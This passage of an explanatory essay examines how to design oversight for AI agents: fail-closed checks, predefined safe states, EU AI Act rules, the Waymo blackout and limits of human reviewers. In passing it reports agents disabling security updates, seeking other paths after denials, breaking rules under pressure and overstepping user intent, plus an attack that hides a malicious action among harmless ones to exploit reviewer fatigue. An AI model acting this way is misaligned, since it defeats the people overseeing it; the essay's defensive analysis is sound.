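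The drawback is that agents can work only when the check works. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If an action needs approval from three such services and they fail at different times, agents are blocked for about 26 hours a year. Brief timeouts can affect even more work. If one check in a thousand times out and a task needs forty checks, about 4% of tasks hit at least one timeout. If an overload raises the rate to one in a hundred, about 33% of tasks do. Retrying helps with random timeouts but makes an overload worse.

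Blocked work also creates pressure to remove the check. During outages, staff have bypassed checks that stopped urgent work, and some of those checks stayed off afterward. An agent may do the same if it can. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries jointly wrote, warns that an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A check that fails closed therefore has to be reliable enough for people to tolerate, and the agent must be unable to turn it off.

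Failing closed can also prevent an agent from reaching a safe state. If the permission service approves deleting the old route and then goes down, the host will block the new route and leave the offices disconnected. The host should therefore get permission for both the change and its reversal before the agent starts.

Granting permissions in advance is also risky. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about "stale" approvals, which a host keeps using after they should have expired. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-service agent. The agent still relies on permissions from when it started, so the attacker can use the agent to reach sensitive account functions. A permission to restore one named route within the next fifteen minutes would be far less useful to an attacker.

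The agencies recommend checking every request with a central policy service. This avoids stale approvals, but a single outage can stop every agent. They also recommend backup arrangements and avoiding single points of failure, so a company that follows the advice needs several copies of the service. These copies should have separate capacity, or the same surge could overload all of them.

### Deciding by consequence

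A middle position is to let some actions through during an outage and block others. Let p be the chance that the check would have stopped the action, h the harm it would have prevented, and d the cost of delaying a legitimate action. Letting the action through has the lower expected cost if

p · h < (1 − p) · d

Suppose the check normally stops 1% of refunds, and each delayed customer costs the retailer $1 in extra support. Letting a $20 refund through costs 20 cents on average, and blocking it costs 99 cents, so the host should let it through. Letting a $500 refund through costs $5 on average, so the host should block it.

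But the 1% comes from normal days. If an attacker has deliberately overloaded the check, nearly every request during the outage could be fraudulent. The host should therefore also limit the total number of refunds. With refunds of up to $20 and a limit of 50 a day, the retailer can lose at most $1,000 a day. The limit has to apply per day because, if it applied per outage, an attacker could collect $1,000 each time they caused one.

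| Action while the permission service is down | Rule |
|---|---|
| Look up the current customer's order | Allow and log |
| Save a draft for staff | Allow |
| Refund $20 or less | Allow up to 50 a day |
| Refund more than $20 | Block |
| Change the account that receives a refund | Block |
| Delete logs | Block |
| Reverse a change the agent has just made | Allow if approved in advance |
| Anything else | Block |

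Some agents already need approval for only certain actions in normal operation. IMDA reports that Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but by default needs approval to edit them, run commands or make network requests.

The main objection to this approach is that someone may put an action in the wrong group. For example, they might class reading as harmless, although an agent that can read every customer's record could irreversibly leak thousands of them, so the table allows lookups only for the current customer. Exceptions are also harder to test than a single rule and, like Amazon's fallback code, rarely run. The best default is therefore to fail closed, with a short list of exceptions that each have a fixed maximum loss. Failing closed everywhere is reasonable for an agent whose work can wait.

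Monitors need a different rule, because they watch actions without approving them. The host can't tell a broken monitor from a working one that has found no problems, since neither raises an alarm. A monitor should therefore send the host a regular signal that it is working. If the signals stop, the host should start no new tasks and bring the running ones to their safe states. If the signal comes every ten seconds and the host reacts after three missed signals, an agent making four calls per second could make about 120 unmonitored calls before the host reacts.

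### Who should define the safe state

The people who run the process and the engineers who build the host should define its safe state together. In the hospital, the supply manager knows which shortages would hurt patients, and the engineers know what the software can enforce. A senior manager should accept the risk that remains. The company that sells the agent can provide a way to stop it, but it can't know how much fluid the hospital has.

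They should write the definition down before deployment. It could be as short as this:

| | Hospital supply agent |
|---|---|
| Stop when | The budget falls to the reserve, the same call fails five times, or the monitor's signal stops |
| Before stopping | Confirm or cancel the order in progress |
| Keep running | Routine orders, by ordinary software, up to $10,000 a day |
| Tell | The on-call supply manager, who must answer within four hours |
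| Safe for | 24 hours |
| Restart | Only by the supply manager |

The model shouldn't make up its own safe state when it reaches a limit, because it may have no tokens left to reason with or may itself be malfunctioning. It might also be following an attacker's instructions, such as a message claiming that the safest thing to do in an emergency is to move all the money to another account. *PropensityBench* also found that models broke rules more often under pressure. Some safe states need to be prepared in advance, for example by putting a manager on call or saving the old network settings. A hospital, for example, can test a written plan by stopping the agent on an ordinary weekday and again on a holiday weekend.

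The Australian Cyber Security Centre applies the same principle to human approval and says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs it. IMDA also prefers limits that software enforces over limits written into the agent's instructions.

A written plan may not fit an unexpected situation, and the model may have more information about that situation than the people who wrote the plan had. The host can use this information by letting the model choose among safe states that people have already approved. For instance, the network agent could recommend restoring the old route because the new one looks unreliable. If none of the approved states fits, the agent should report that to a person, and the host should follow the plan in the meantime.

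### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act currently requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market and either build them in or leave them for the customer to implement. The stop requirement covers a halt ordered by a person, so it doesn't settle what should happen when an agent's budget runs out while no one is watching.

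Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors (European Commission, *Article 15*). It says providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", so such plans are optional. Recital 75, one of the Act's introductory notes, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely when it detects certain anomalies or goes outside predetermined boundaries (DATUREX, *Recital 75*). A budget could count as one of those boundaries. But for the hospital's supply agent, interruption alone isn't safe, and a backup would be more useful. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

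The AI Act covers agents even though it doesn't define the term. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a working description of an agent as a system that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. Articles 14 and 15 of the Act apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it does. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that repairs a network might be, if it serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordering supplies or trading shares, so the requirement for a safe halt probably doesn't cover these uses, two of the cases in which stopping does harm.

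The requirements also don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, and extended the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a deadline of December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses, instead of the original August 2026. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028.

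A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and that a business continuity plan restore the process the system supports. Separating the two is sensible, because a hospital that switches off an agent still needs supplies. The provider should also document how to interrupt the system.

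One of the guide's examples is a smart insulin pump that needs a doctor's approval for every dose. This protects the patient from a wrong dose, but if the doctor is unreachable, the patient gets no new dose, which can also be dangerous. The guide doesn't specify a safe state for the pump, so a continuity plan would have to provide one, such as a dose schedule that the doctor has approved in advance.

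### What official guidance on agents recommends

The joint guidance released on May 1 by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, is more specific about agents. It recommends a fail-safe default in which an uncertain agent stops and refers the problem to a person. It also recommends graceful degradation, which can conflict with that default. An uncertain supply agent should stop placing unusual orders but continue placing routine ones.

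The conflict is smaller if companies also follow the guidance to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Stopping and asking a person is a good default for a research assistant. A company that gives an agent control of a live network or an open trading position is not following that guidance, and the agent needs a safe state designed for its task.

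## Human reviewers as a limited resource

When a host can't tell whether an action is safe, the usual last resort is to ask a person. But a person can review only so many requests an hour, and waits become long well before requests arrive at that rate.

### How long a request waits

Suppose someone in accounts approves requests from the forty invoice agents and needs two minutes for each on average. The reviewer can then decide μ = 30 requests an hour. If λ requests arrive per hour, the mean time from request to decision, in hours, is

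1 / (μ − λ)

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision | Share that takes over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 3 minutes | Almost none |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 36 | 100% | Grows without end | Eventually nearly all |

The formula assumes that a single reviewer takes requests in order, that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that decision times vary randomly around the average (an exponential distribution). Waits grow before the reviewer is fully busy because idle time can't be used later, when several requests arrive close together.

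Round-the-clock operation and repeat requests can both overload a review queue unnoticed. A reviewer who decides 30 requests an hour for eight hours gets through 240 a day, so agents that run day and night can send an average of only 10 an hour. Rejections can also add to the load, because agents look for another path after a denial, as *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, notes. If one request in five leads to a further request, 24 an hour during the reviewer's shift become 24 / (1 − 0.2) = 30. This equals the reviewer's full capacity, so the queue never reaches a stable length.

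Adding reviewers shortens response times even when the workload per reviewer stays the same. Two people who share a queue of 48 requests an hour respond in under six minutes on average, faster than the single reviewer who receives 24. This estimate also assumes that requests arrive independently.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from remote staff and wait for an answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was new, and they had worked during smaller outages.

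According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and responses slowed. Cars waiting for confirmation stood at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and began to park the cars or call them back.

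Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped several times, so the count of more than 1,500 stalled cars in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) is too high. Not every stop happened at a dark signal, and over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

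The remaining stops caused harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline for resolving blockages was therefore overloaded too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review, warns in general terms that an exception route needs its own capacity, or a second queue forms in front of it.

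In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). One person for about 43 cars can be enough when the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need the same help at once.

The forty invoice agents have the same weakness. Together they normally send the reviewer 24 requests an hour. If a bank changes its payment form and all forty ask for help within a minute, the last one waits about 80 minutes, even if the queue was empty before. New requests keep arriving at 24 an hour, so the reviewer reduces the backlog by only six an hour and needs almost seven hours to clear it. A company that plans its staffing from the daily average will miss this risk, so it should also consider which single event could stop every agent.

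The order in which staff answer can matter too. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

### What changed afterward

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the confirmations they need. At a city hearing in March, its representatives described a triage system and better staffing for surges, but KQED reports that they couldn't say how many people the company had added. They also said Waymo hadn't paused service at once because its protocol is to let riders finish their trips and because the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

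Officials have looked mainly at the remote staff and the hotline. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies and asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Markey's office says that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Since July 1, state law has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

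San Francisco's mayor wrote to the state about Waymo's traffic disruptions after another breakdown on July 4. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo cars caused backups during flooding in November, and that the company then paused its whole San Francisco service before the next storms. Pausing early prevents a surge of requests, but no one can get a ride during the pause.

### When reviewers approve almost everything

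Reviewers can keep the queue short by approving requests without reading them. This is harder to notice than a long queue because every measure of speed still looks good.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

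A test with a known right answer gives better evidence of how well people review requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but so may the fact that testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Neither explains why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automatic screen that blocked 89% of the same commands.

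Part of the problem may be how little the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the command would do. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever that script contains.

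Outside the laboratory, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, through 11,429 reviews:

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median delay before a review also rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, which suggests a growing backlog. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers were approving agents'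 code out of habit, but I don't consider this settled.

Users can also stop reviewing individual actions altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising.

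Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what follows if reviewers do tire. The chance that the reviewer judges the n-th request correctly is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, 60% at the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th on. In a test with 125 actions and C = 50, asking about all of them let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about the riskiest 72% let only 22% through.

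An attacker can exploit the same curve by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a host that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the host sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the curve rather than measuring it in people, and a reviewer who tires this way will necessarily do worse when asked about everything. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more requests, but they started near 17%, whereas Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Sending fewer requests is therefore unlikely to be enough unless each one is also easier to judge.

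### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to cap pending requests. If each of the forty invoice agents may have only one request open, no more than forty requests can be waiting. This is backpressure in which the receiver is a person, and it leaves agents idle while they wait. The cap also fails if the company starts 400 agents, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the host slows requests down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* instead caps the reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers then don't have to rush, but the queue still grows if more work arrives than they can do in that time.

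Ranking requests by consequence gets the important ones answered first. Suppose 5 of the 29 requests an hour are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next. Their mean time to a decision falls from an hour to about 4 minutes, and the mean for the other 24 rises to 72 minutes. The average across all requests is still an hour, because ranking adds no capacity. Somebody also has to decide what counts as urgent or risky. Turan had a model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

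Grouping similar requests saves time. If all forty agents stop at the new payment form, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on one decision for all of them instead of 80 minutes on forty separate ones. Waymo's marking of a blackout region works similarly. But a wrong answer then applies to all forty agents, and one unusual payment may go unnoticed in the group. Approving a plan instead of each step is another form of grouping, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans. But the agent may then depart from the plan, so the host has to check each step against it.

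Automatic screening removes the most requests. Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when it ran in a sandbox, where it could do little damage, and its actions there were approved automatically, according to an Anthropic figure in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That reduction would turn 150 requests an hour into 24, but the remaining requests are probably harder. If each takes five minutes instead of two, the reviewer can decide only 12 an hour and still falls behind. A sandbox also protects only what someone has configured it to protect.

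Anthropic's auto mode uses a model instead of a person to screen actions. In an early evaluation, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. No person reviews the actions it misses. Anthropic says the screen is an improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who actually read every request. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode hands decisions back to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

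A company needs to know whether its reviewers are still reading requests before they decide on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests adding known bad requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. These tests take up some of the reviewers' time, and the host must ensure that a test request never runs if a reviewer approves it.

The host needs a stated default for requests that nobody answers. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents, requires every request to a reviewer to include how long the action stays reversible. If the reviewer can't answer within that time, the host refuses the action. Where refusing would do harm, the company has to choose another default using the criteria for a safe state.

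A deadline also shortens the queue if the host withdraws expired requests. At 29 requests an hour without withdrawals, 61% would be answered only after more than half an hour. If the host withdraws every request that the reviewer hasn't started within 30 minutes, only about 5% go unanswered. At 60 an hour, though, half of all requests expire and get the default outcome, however hard the reviewer works. The Waymo cars also had a default, which was to keep waiting, and it left them stopped in the middle of the street.
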